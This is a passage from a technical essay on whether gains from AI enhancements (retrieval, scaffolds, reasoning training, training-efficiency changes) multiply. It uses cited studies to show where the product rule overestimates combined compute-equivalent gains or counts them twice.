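Claims about synergy with retrieval need the same care. Retrieval means searching a document collection and putting the results in the model's prompt. *RAG or Fine-tuning?* (2025) claims synergy between fine-tuning and retrieval in code completion because fine-tuned models beat plain ones when both used retrieval. With one search method, the gap was 3.7 points in exact matches. This shows that fine-tuning still helps when the model has retrieval, but synergy would require it to help more than it does without retrieval. Similarly, *Bridging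 the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025) calls prompting and fine-tuning complementary and says that the benefit of fine-tuning depends on the quality of the prompt.

*Investigating the performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and fine-tuning* (Lakatos, Pollner and colleagues, 2024) found that adding retrieval to a fine-tuned model can also lower its performance. The study used models of the GPT-J and Llama 2 generation, so the result may not apply to newer ones.

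Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, varied eight stages of a retrieval system, with GPT-5.1 writing the answers. Three changes that each improved the ranking of documents had separate gains that added up to 47%, but the pipeline with all three gained only 17%. Across 17 combinations, the shortfall ranged from 7% to 72% of the predicted gain, with a median of 41%. Levy and colleagues suggest that a reranker, which sorts the search results again, had already done part of another change's filtering. The pipeline with all three changes also differed from the baseline in other stages, so this overlap may not explain its whole shortfall.

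Their other measure, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved documents support, showed no overlap. The separate gains predicted an improvement of 28%, and the best pipeline improved by 32%. That small excess is poor evidence of compounding, because the winner's curse applies to the best pipeline and each configuration answered only 56 questions for this measure. Levy and colleagues had also declared in advance a test of whether pairwise interactions explain at least 20% of the variance in this measure, and the interactions explained less than that. Individual pairs still differed from the sum of their separate gains. With one method of checking answers, splitting a question into parts did 4.7 points better than the sum predicted, while expanding the question did 4.1 points worse.

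Levy and colleagues also found that a stronger answer-writing model improved the simplest pipeline far more than the most elaborate one. A more elaborate pipeline partly substitutes for a stronger model, as extra agents partly substitute for a more capable single agent in the experiments by Kim and colleagues.

### Scaffolds and reasoning effort

Many current models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they write before answering. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports tests of one model at several effort settings in three coding scaffolds. More effort made the agent write more in every scaffold, but accuracy was only loosely related to effort. On Terminal-Bench, where scores were already near the top, the choice of scaffold affected accuracy at least as much as the effort setting did.

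Testing every combination of effort setting and scaffold doesn't fully separate their effects, because a scaffold can make a model reason more at the same setting. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a scaffold that asks OpenAI's coding agent Codex to stop and report its difficulties. With the scaffold, Codex used more tokens than the baseline in every comparison, at the same effort setting. Some of the extra tokens may result from success, since an agent that reaches more levels of a game keeps playing for longer. To find out whether the scaffold adds anything beyond extra reasoning, an experimenter would have to match the total number of tokens used with and without it.

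A scaffold can also duplicate reasoning that the model does anyway. In *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026), coding agents with a scratchpad tool mostly used it to write down thoughts similar to those they produced without it. The scratchpad would then overlap almost completely with the model's own reasoning, though it might still be useful for a model that doesn't reason before acting.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

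A component's Shapley value is its share of the total gain from a stack. It is the average change in score when that component is added, taken over every possible order of adding the components. With two components, there are only two orders. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 10.1 with neither tools nor reflection, 36.9 with tools alone, 7.9 with reflection alone and 44.1 with both.

1. If tools come first, they add 26.8 points and reflection then adds 7.2.
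2. If reflection comes first, it adds −2.2 points and tools then add 36.2.
3. The averages are 31.5 for tools and 2.5 for reflection, which sum to the total gain of 34.

Each value equals the component's separate gain plus half the 9.4-point interaction. This is a fair division, since neither component produces the interaction alone. But reflection's value of 2.5 isn't a good prediction of its effect with or without tools, because reflection lowers the score by 2.2 points without them and raises it by 7.2 with them.

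Enhancements that combine in very different ways can also have identical Shapley values. Two enhancements each get a value of 10 if they independently add 10 points each, but also if each adds nothing alone and the two together add 20. A developer can't determine from the values alone what happens when only one is present, and the values contain no information about a third enhancement that wasn't in the experiment.

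In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, all run by a small Llama 3 model by default. They replaced the small model with each of nine stronger models in every possible subset of modules, which gives 16 combinations per model. They then built new agents from modules with high Shapley values, mixing modules from different models.

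They say that combining modules with high values leads to predictable gains. We can roughly check this against their results if we assume that each mixed agent used the highest-valued model for every module. The third column below adds those four values to the default agent's score.

| Task | Default agent, % | Default plus the four highest values, % | Mixed agent, % | Best single model in all modules, % |
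| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 18.0 | 96.1 | 83.8 | 86.6 |
| Ticket ordering | 19.9 | 95.8 | 67.2 | 62.9 |
| Online shopping | 26.3 | 62.6 | 43.3 | 37.5 |
| Navigation planning | 58.7 | 78.9 | 74.4 | 71.9 |
| Theorem proving | 5.5 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 85.3 |

The sum was almost exact for theorem proving, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest value for three of the four modules. That mix was close to a combination they had already tested. On the other four tasks, the sum was between 4 and 29 points too high. Part of the error is probably the winner's curse, because each prediction uses the highest of nine noisy values. The values were still useful for choosing modules, since the mixed agent beat every single model on four of the five tasks. In mathematics, however, it did worse than simply using Qwen 2.5 throughout. (On two further tasks, the reported best combination only equalled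 Claude's own score.)

Liu fitted a formula that gives each component a fixed number of points, and it explained 92% of the variance among the 32 small-model scores. Liu concludes from this that developers can assess components independently. But whether the agent has tools explains 86% of the variance by itself, so the formula could fit this well and still be wrong about whether reflection helps an agent that already has tools.

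### Which results can become CEGs

Only an experiment that includes plain models at several levels of training compute can give a CEG. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of GPT-5.2, so the Lean results can't be converted to a CEG. Kim and colleagues rank their models by an index of ability instead of compute. The models in the prompt-search experiments are about the same size and come from different families. A baseline curve wouldn't make sense for the document rankings in the retrieval study, because they mostly measure the search system rather than the language model that writes the answer.

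Two model sizes aren't always enough to calculate a compute-equivalent gain (CEG). In the module experiments by Yang and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 1.6% on ticket ordering, compared with 19.9% for the 8-billion-parameter default. Because the baseline score falls with scale, no CEG exists for that task.

Liu's experiment comes closest. If both Llama models trained on the same amount of text, the larger one took about 9 times as much training compute. Without any components, the small model scored 4.7 and the larger one 10.1, a gain of about 5.7 points per tenfold increase in compute. On that curve, matching the 23.7 points that tools added to the small model would take more than 10,000 times the training compute, but this estimate is meaningless because the instructions for tools also tell the agent how to submit an answer. The agents without tools failed partly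 because they lacked that instruction, and more training compute wouldn't necessarily fix that.

Agents with tools make a better baseline. Their score rose from 28.4 with the small model to 36.9 with the large one, so the 7.2 points that reflection added on the large model correspond to a compute-equivalent gain of about 6x. Using the small model's ten-run average of 23.3 instead lowers the estimate to about 3x. Both estimates measure the marginal gain from adding reflection to an agent that already has tools, and both rely on a single run of the large model. On the small model, reflection made the agent worse.

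## Efficiency gains in model training as a test of multiplication

Researchers who train language models also state their improvements as compute multipliers. A better architecture, cleaner data or a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training) lets them reach the same performance with less compute, and the ratio of the old compute to the new is a CEG. They can usually measure this gain more accurately than the gain from a prompt or a scaffold, because they can use loss instead of a benchmark score. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and it falls smoothly as training compute grows.

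The separate gains can also be compared with an outside estimate of the total effect of better methods. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 published test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues put the total gain at 22,000x and try to account for it.

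The total is uncertain. The 90% interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months, and at 22 months the gain over eleven years is only 64x. The central figure is also ambiguous, since halving every 8 months for eleven full years gives 93,000x. Ho has since written in Epoch AI's newsletter that his model wrongly assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

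### Removing one part at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and swapped single components for older ones, a procedure known as ablation. For each swap they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| What the change affects | Older choice | Newer choice | CEG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the network rescales its signals | After each block | Before each block | 1.87x |
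| Optimiser | SGD | AdamW | 1.67x |
| How the model represents word order | Sinusoidal encoding | Rotary encoding | 1.44x |
| Activation function, a step inside each block | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17x |
| How the network rescales its signals | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09x |
| How the learning rate changes during training | Various schedules | Various schedules | under 1.05x |

They then reverted at once everything except the optimiser. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted efficiency gain of 3.55x for the modern version over this "Retro Transformer", but the measured gain was 1.33x. Including the earlier move from LSTMs to Transformers, the predicted gain was 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x. This second comparison adds little to the first, because both of its figures include a factor of about 6 for the move from LSTMs.

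The size of the shortfall depends on how the gain is measured. Curves fitted through many model sizes give a gain of 1.33x, which is 37% of the product, while individual training runs give 2.7x, which is 76%.

Gundlach and colleagues call these gains sub-multiplicative, meaning that the separate gains multiply to more than the combined gain. Because they measured each gain by removing a part from the finished model, this suggests that the changes compound rather than overlap. Suppose two changes are worth 1.5x each on the old model and 4x together, so they compound. Removing either one from the new model reduces the gain from 4x to 1.5x, a factor of 2.7. The two factors multiply to 7.1x, well above the true 4x. If the changes instead overlap, at 3x each and 4x together, removing either one reduces the gain by a factor of only 1.3, and the two factors multiply to 1.8x.

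So if the measurements are right, some of the modern components compound. This fits the paper's explanation, which is that a Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Poor tuning could have the same effect, since the team readjusted only the learning rate after each swap. Calculating an interaction ratio would require adding the modern components to the Retro Transformer one at a time.

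### Gains that grow with scale

The 7.9x covers every architectural change that Gundlach and colleagues tested in combination. They multiply it by estimates from other papers of 2x for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each word), 3x for better data and 1.6x for better tokenizers, which split text into pieces. The result is about 76x, or 1/290 of the 22,000x they want to explain. Interactions among the tested components can't account for this gap, because using the predicted 21.7x instead of the measured 7.9x would still leave the result more than 100 times too low.

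They attribute most of the gap to scale. To test this, they trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. Reaching one level of loss took an LSTM 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer, and reaching a lower loss took it 29 times as much. But the curves for the modern and Retro Transformers were almost parallel, so the smaller changes seem to reduce the compute needed by about the same factor throughout the range.

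The gain from "Chinchilla rebalancing" also depends on scale. Guidelines from 2020 recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that data should grow as fast as model size. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from a published formula for loss rather than measuring it, and they assumed that developers had followed each guideline in turn.

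For training runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, they combine the gains like this:

1. The move from LSTMs to Transformers trained under the old guidelines gives 352x.
2. Chinchilla rebalancing gives 3.7x.
3. Mixture-of-experts and the smaller changes give 2.6x, with the smaller changes entered at their measured combined value rather than their product.
4. The total is about 3,360x, and the first two steps contribute 88% of its orders of magnitude.

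This is also multiplication, but of marginal gains, so the product is right if each factor holds at the scale where it is applied. The LSTM factor is the least reliable. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho criticises the study for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude of compute. The total is also very sensitive to the difference between the two slopes. It becomes 485x if that difference is 25% smaller and 35,860x if it is 25% larger.

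That leaves 6.5x unexplained, which Gundlach and colleagues suggest could come from data, tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in the slopes. A higher estimate of the gain from mixture-of-experts could also remove it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that put the gain at 7x and 20x rather than 2x, and both found that it grows with compute. Using 7x would shrink the unexplained factor to about 1.9x, and using 20x would push the reconstruction above 22,000x.

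In figures from an earlier version of the paper, measured progress depends heavily on compute scale. According to Forethought, progress up to 2025 was 21,400x when compute grew as it did historically, but only 155x when compute was held at 10^18 FLOP. Measured progress also depends on the reference model. A series of larger and larger mixture-of-experts models appears to gain 63% in efficiency per year when compared with LSTMs, but nothing after the first model when compared with ordinary Transformers, because the paper assumes a constant 2x gain over Transformers.

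### A small test in which the product nearly holds

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, added changes to a plain model instead of removing them from a modern one. They used nanoGPT, a simple open-source version of GPT-2, in two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and trained every variant for 50,000 steps. They also trained one model of each size with three of the changes together, which allows a direct test of the product rule.

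| Change | CEG, 50 million parameters | CEG, 110 million parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run the same calculation | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| Product of these three | 3.65x | 1.92x |
| These three together, measured | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention, which skips some links between words | 0.52x | 0.96x |

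The interaction ratios are 0.95 and 0.94. FlashAttention shouldn't change the loss, so its 1.06x gain on the smaller model is probably noise, and noise of that size would be enough to explain why either ratio is below 1.

A change of scale made much more difference. The combined gain fell from 3.48x to 1.80x when the model roughly doubled in size. Multiplying the separate gains from the smaller model would have overestimated the larger model's combined gain by a factor of two, almost entirely because the separate gains were smaller in the larger model.

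Sanderson and colleagues call a change compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if its main benefit appears only at high compute. They put layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention in the first group, and multi-query and sparse attention in the second. The experiment supports these labels only weakly. Layer normalisation and rotary encoding helped at both model sizes, but less on the larger model. Multi-query and sparse attention went from harmful on the smaller model to roughly neutral on the larger one, so no change helped only at the larger size. The evidence for large compute-dependent gains comes from published results, such as a gain of 20x to 50x for the Transformer in translation.

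The figures for the larger model are also inconsistent. Multi-query and sparse attention both ended with a lower loss than the plain model after the same number of steps. Both should therefore score at least 1x under Sanderson and colleagues' definition of CEG, but the reported figures are 0.93x and 0.96x.

FlashAttention cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes on the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes on the larger. A reader commenting on the essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argues that such speed-ups add rather than multiply. Making attention three times faster doesn't make the whole run three times faster. But when each speed-up is measured over the whole run, the combined effect of two that act on separate parts of the work is slightly more than their product. For example, if one saves 20% of the original time and the other saves 40%, their separate speed-ups are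 1.25x and 1.67x, which multiply to 2.1x. Together they save 60% of the time, which is a speed-up of 2.5x.

### Better data and better models together

The most direct recent test, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), uses much larger improvements. Patel and Han chose one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models with combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

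Better data gave a gain of 12x over the six years, and better recipes gave 3.7x, for a product of 44x. Patel and Han also compared the 2019 recipe and data directly with those of 2025, and report a joint gain of 1.57x per year, which compounds to about 15x. If the separate gains also start from the 2019 combination, the interaction ratio is about 0.34. The newer recipes would then improve a model that already had the newer data by only 1.25x.

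Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two gains as mostly independent, because a formula that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and each dataset explains 88% of the variance in scores. As with Liu's formula for agent components, a good overall fit doesn't guarantee a good prediction for any one combination. The remaining 12% also includes noise, since they trained each combination in this comparison only once.

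The score gains from two improvements can also add exactly while their CEGs fail to multiply. Small models often score near chance on multiple-choice questions and improve faster once they get past that level. When the baseline curve steepens like this, the last few points take less compute than the first few, so the pair's CEG falls below the product. Scale may also matter. Patel and Han measure how much compute an improvement saves, so a larger combined saving means a smaller training run, where the newer recipes may help less.

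Their result casts doubt on another product. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an essay by one of the people behind the LSTM study, analyses a competition to train a small GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The essay estimates the gains since 2019 at about 30x, then multiplies by 10x for better data and better use of it to get 300x, though nobody measured the combined gain. If data and training methods overlap as much as they seem to in Patel and Han's experiment, 300x is about three times too high.

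The competition's records, like AlphaCode's results, come from adding one technique after another, so they can't test the product rule. They do offer evidence about scale, since the accumulated improvements helped nearly as much at 1.5 billion parameters as at 124 million. The competition's founder expects some of the tricks not to work on larger models.

### From training to prompts and tools

When the product of known gains differs from an estimated total, the cause may be untested innovations, gains that change with scale, or interactions between innovations. These studies only partly separate these causes. The scaling runs by Gundlach and colleagues isolate the effect of scale for LSTMs, but only up to modest compute. Their ablations test for interactions in one small model, and any remaining difference could come from untested innovations or an error in the total. Patel and Han avoid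 untested innovations by measuring the combination themselves, but they can't fully separate interactions from scale.

The interaction ratios don't carry over to prompts, tools and scaffolds. Most of the training changes help a model learn the same task from less compute, whereas a tool can supply information the model never had. Unlike training changes, post-training enhancements can also compete for inference compute. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) notes that the nanoGPT study he co-authored left out chain of thought, retrieval, fine-tuning and choosing among several answers. He expects those applied at inference to scale differently.

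The warning about scale probably does apply to AI enhancements. An assessor who measures a scaffold's gain on a small open model and applies it to a frontier model takes the same risk as someone who uses the 50-million-parameter results for a model twice the size. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers is likely to help large models more, because a model has to succeed occasionally before training can reinforce its successes. It calls the evidence suggestive and knows of no study that reports how the technique's CEG varies with training compute.

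## What happens to a gain when newer models already include it

Users once had to ask a language model to reason step by step. Developers now train models to do this before answering, and also to use tools and carry out long tasks. Most published CEGs for these techniques are for models without such training. A forecaster who applies one of these multipliers to a newer model may count the same improvement twice, once in the model's own score and again as an enhancement.

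The product should use the technique's marginal gain on the new model. If the model's training already provides the technique's full benefit, that gain is 1x, however large it was on older models.

### Reasoning training

OpenAI's o1 was the first widely known reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after o1's release, Epoch AI estimated its CEG over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped baseline curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models and read the gain off it.

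On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, the estimate was about 9x. Epoch AI repeated the calculation with two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, and with other versions of o1 and its successor o3. The estimates range from 1x to 100x, with a central value of around 10x.

Anthropic's models gave similar figures, assuming Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's CEG with its largest thinking budget was four times higher on Mock AIME than on GPQA Diamond. Of the two mathematics tests, OpenAI's models gained more on Mock AIME, while Anthropic's gained more on MATH.

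Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could divide the 10x gain between training and thinking time. The two contributed about equally, roughly 3x each. Because the 10x already includes the benefit of longer thinking, multiplying it by a separate gain for extra inference compute would count that benefit twice.

Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain. One known error probably makes them too low. Later GPT models had better training methods as well as more compute, but the curve is drawn as if compute produced the whole improvement, which makes it too steep. A steeper curve reaches o1's score with less extra compute.

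### Asking a reasoning model to think step by step

If reasoning training already teaches a model to think step by step, a chain-of-thought prompt should add little. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested old and new models on the same 980 mock exam questions for financial analysts. The models answered under two prompts, one for a direct answer and one for step-by-step thinking with an explanation. The table shows how many points the step-by-step prompt added.

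| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | +5.5 | +4.5 | −2.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | +7.6 | +14.2 | +6.1 | +0.3 |
| GPT-4o | +10.6 | +2.3 | +5.3 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5 | +0.6 | −1.7 | +1.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.4 | 0.0 | +2.3 | +4.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | −0.6 | −1.2 | −1.5 | +5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +1.2 |
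| Grok 4 | +1.1 | +1.2 | 0.0 | +9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.8 | +5.6 |

The first two levels exaggerate how much less the prompt helps newer models, because the six newest score between 85 and 98% on them and have little room to improve. The multiple-choice part of Level III is a fairer test, because the newest models score 74 to 84% on it without the prompt. The prompt raised their scores there by an average of 0.4 percentage points, or about half a question out of 132, compared with 5 or 6 points for GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

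The written answers show the opposite pattern. Four of the newest models gained about 5 points or more, while GPT-4 gained almost nothing. An AI model graded these answers, and Patel and colleagues warn that such graders may favour longer ones. Reasoning models usually keep their reasoning separate from the answer, so asking them to explain could make the graded text longer without improving the reasoning.

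For multiple-choice questions, at least, the product rule fails about as badly as it can. The 2023 survey's 9x for chain of thought, multiplied by 9x for reasoning training, gives 81x. If the prompt adds nothing to a reasoning model, the right figure is 9x and the interaction ratio is 0.11. (The two gains come from different benchmarks, so this only shows the size of the mistake.)

On newer models, more elaborate prompts can even reduce accuracy. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested a prompt that forbids the model to use common sense or any number the problem doesn't state. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 97% with these rules and 93% with a simple request to reason step by step. GPT-5 scored 94.0% with the rules and 96.4% with the simple request, apparently because it took the rules too literally. The GPT-4o difference is only four problems out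 of 100, and Khan ran each prompt once. GPT-5 was tested on 1,317 problems and made about 31 more errors with the rules.

However, chain-of-thought prompts can still help models already trained to reason. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven small reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics. Chain-of-thought prompts, with or without worked examples, raised accuracy in 72% of cases. On a hard competition exam, prompts with worked examples raised the largest model's accuracy from 10% to 43%.

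But that model seems to have malfunctioned without the examples. It averaged 414 self-corrections per question on the competition paper, and the examples cut this to fewer than three. On the MATH benchmark it scored 42% without the examples, while a related model a quarter of its size scored 64%. Much of the gain probably came from stopping the model from correcting itself over and over. This helps anyone who uses such a model, but it is a poor guide to how much the examples would help a model whose developer has already fixed the problem.

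### Coding scaffolds and time horizons

Developers now build scaffolds for their own models and sell them as products. METR (2026) checked whether these products lengthen a model's time horizon compared with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds:

- ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. METR compared it with Anthropic's Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.5.
- Triframe has one copy of the model give advice, several propose actions and several rate the proposals. METR compared it with OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.

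METR then randomly resampled the results many times. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. A shortage of tokens doesn't seem to explain Claude Code's result, because quadrupling its token budget barely changed its time horizon.

One explanation is that the models have absorbed the skills a coding scaffold used to add. Another, which METR's observations suggest, is that Codex and Claude Code are designed for a human to check in. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering the user further work, although no user was there. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed its four-step plan to the end and submitted a poor solution instead of starting again.

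The test could also have missed a moderate gain. In a separate note, METR (2026) put the time horizon of Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparing two scaffolds on the same tasks removes only some of this uncertainty. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that ten times the effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. At that rate, a scaffold that lengthened the horizon by half would have a CEG of about 2.5x, which is large enough to matter when gains are multiplied together.

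### A harness that took the score from 63 to 99.9%

ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of general intelligence, found a far larger effect in September 2026. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The score compares the player's number of actions with a typical human's. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, or scaffolds. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry notes forward. The Provider Adapter uses the context-management features that the developer built for the model.

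| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Measured in points, the gains from reasoning effort and the Adapter overlap almost completely. Raising reasoning effort from none to the maximum adds 27.5 points on the Standard harness but 1.9 on the Adapter. Adding the separate gains would predict a score of 124%, so part of the overlap arises because scores can't exceed 100%.

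OpenAI had already explained why the harness could matter so much in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after each action, and it also drops the oldest turns once the history passes 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old turns with a summary, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI trains its models with both settings and uses both in its products.

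METR swapped one working scaffold for another, while ARC Prize compared a harness that removes part of the memory a model learned to rely on with one that keeps it. An absorbed enhancement can easily produce both results, because adding a second copy does nothing but removing the original greatly reduces performance. The CEG then depends on what counts as the plain model. The Adapter is a huge enhancement over Astra in the Standard harness, but it adds nothing to Astra as OpenAI deploys it, which already has the Adapter's features.

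ARC Prize keeps the bare version because the official leaderboard is meant to measure the model's intelligence rather than the human ingenuity in a specialised harness, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). But scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Anyone who credited the whole difference to the new model and then multiplied by a gain for better context management would count the harness's gain twice.

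### When lost context matters

The kind of task also helps explain why METR and ARC Prize got such different results. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, built short artificial tasks in which an agent needs a fact it saw much earlier. With the full history, a low-cost OpenAI reasoning model gave the right answer every time. When the harness dropped the old turns, the model still succeeded in all 200 episodes where it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 of 200 where it couldn't, which is no better than guessing. An Anthropic model showed the same contrast.

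I expect the choice of context management to matter less on METR's mostly technical tasks than on ARC-AGI-3. An agent that writes software can usually reopen its files and rerun its tests, whereas an agent playing an unfamiliar game may have nowhere to look up the rules it has worked out. Nobody has tested this directly.

Lencevicius also tried to divide the gap between the two harnesses into its parts, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games.

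| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning | Mean score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dropped (Standard) | Yes | Discarded | 9.2 |
| Summarised | Yes | Discarded | 63.1 |
| Summarised | No | Discarded | 36.3 |
| Summarised (Adapter) | No | Kept | 71.8 |

With summaries in place, the notes added 27 points and the retained reasoning added 36. Whether these gains overlap is unknown, because Lencevicius didn't test the two together. The older literature lacks the same combined score. The figures are also uncertain, since each is based on one counted run per game, and two runs of the Standard harness on the same game scored 58 and 18. Lencevicius chose the games for their large published gap, so the effect on other games is probably smaller.

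### Scaffolds still matter for some new models

Newer models' scores can still depend on the scaffold, despite METR's result. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 pairings of model and scaffold on each of three benchmarks of computer work. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in the OpenHands scaffold and 30% in PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI.

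PI sets no time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can block the whole run, but GPT-6 Astra sets its own limits on most commands and does well with little help. Kimi K3, which often sends malformed requests to its tools, scored highest on all three benchmarks in openJiuwen, a harness that recovers from such errors better. One model already does something that another still needs a scaffold for, so the scaffold's gain can't carry over even between two models released in the same year.

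As in METR's tests, a developer's own coding agent was not reliably the best choice for its model. Claude Code gave Opus 5 its highest score on two of the three benchmarks, and Codex did not give GPT-6 Astra its highest score on any of them.

Li and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a model gained 0.6 points from reinforcement learning in its own developer's harness and 22.6 points from reinforcement learning in Codex. A likely explanation is that the model had already learned to use its developer's harness, so it had little left to gain there.

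### How much reinforcement learning has left to find

Some AI researchers argue that current models have little untapped capability that is easy to reach. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever solves the task, so a model can learn on its own the habits that prompts and scaffolds used to impose. On tasks like those in its training, and with a similar inference budget, a clever prompt from an outsider should add little. A much larger inference budget might still help, but the expense would limit its use.

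*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a scaffold that repeatedly refines a model's answers. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. ARC Prize predicts that developers will run general-purpose versions of such scaffolds behind their own interfaces. Users would then get the improvement without seeing it, and could easily count it twice.

Models can also write scaffolds for themselves, though not yet reliably. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had frontier models build a harness for ARC-AGI-3 and revise it twice. The 27 attempts scored anywhere from zero to near-perfect, and scores improved more on the practice games than on new ones.

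The argument is weakest for tasks that are hard to check. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a business plan is harder to grade than a mathematics answer. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved on about 90% of the benchmarks it examined, but hardly at all on a creative writing benchmark and one that involves guessing where a photograph was taken. So a prompt or scaffold for running a business might still provide most of its gain, even if a similar one for mathematics provides none. But the small improvements might also mean that some of these tasks benefit little from reasoning, however well a developer trains for it, and the benchmark scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

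Supporters of the argument reply that an assessor can set a rough limit on the remaining gain by assuming that, with enough effort, a model could do as well on messy tasks as it already does on comparable tasks that are easy to check. This sensibly avoids multiplying old CEGs, but the assessor has to judge which tasks are comparable. It also can't rule out techniques that nobody has thought of. For example, before o1, few people would have guessed that a better way of training GPT-4o's generation would give a tenfold gain.

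### The missing baseline

CEGs for the newest closed models would make these questions easier to settle, but calculating them is nearly impossible without each model's training compute, which is needed to place its score on a baseline curve. OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have published that figure for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, and Epoch AI doesn't appear to have estimated it.

Epoch AI had this problem even with the first reasoning models. It had no compute estimates for Google's Gemini family and too few data points to fit a curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok. Meta's Llama family had no clear reasoning model to compare with its non-reasoning models.

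Models without the enhancements are also disappearing. DeepSeek partly trained DeepSeek-V3, which seems the natural baseline for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on the output of an earlier version of R1. V3 therefore already had some of the enhancement, so measuring R1's gain against it would give too low a figure.

Turning off a model's reasoning also doesn't restore the old kind of baseline, which had no reasoning training. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept about half of its gain, measured in orders of magnitude. With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored twice as high on the Standard harness as it did with low effort, and it scored 96.7% on the Adapter.

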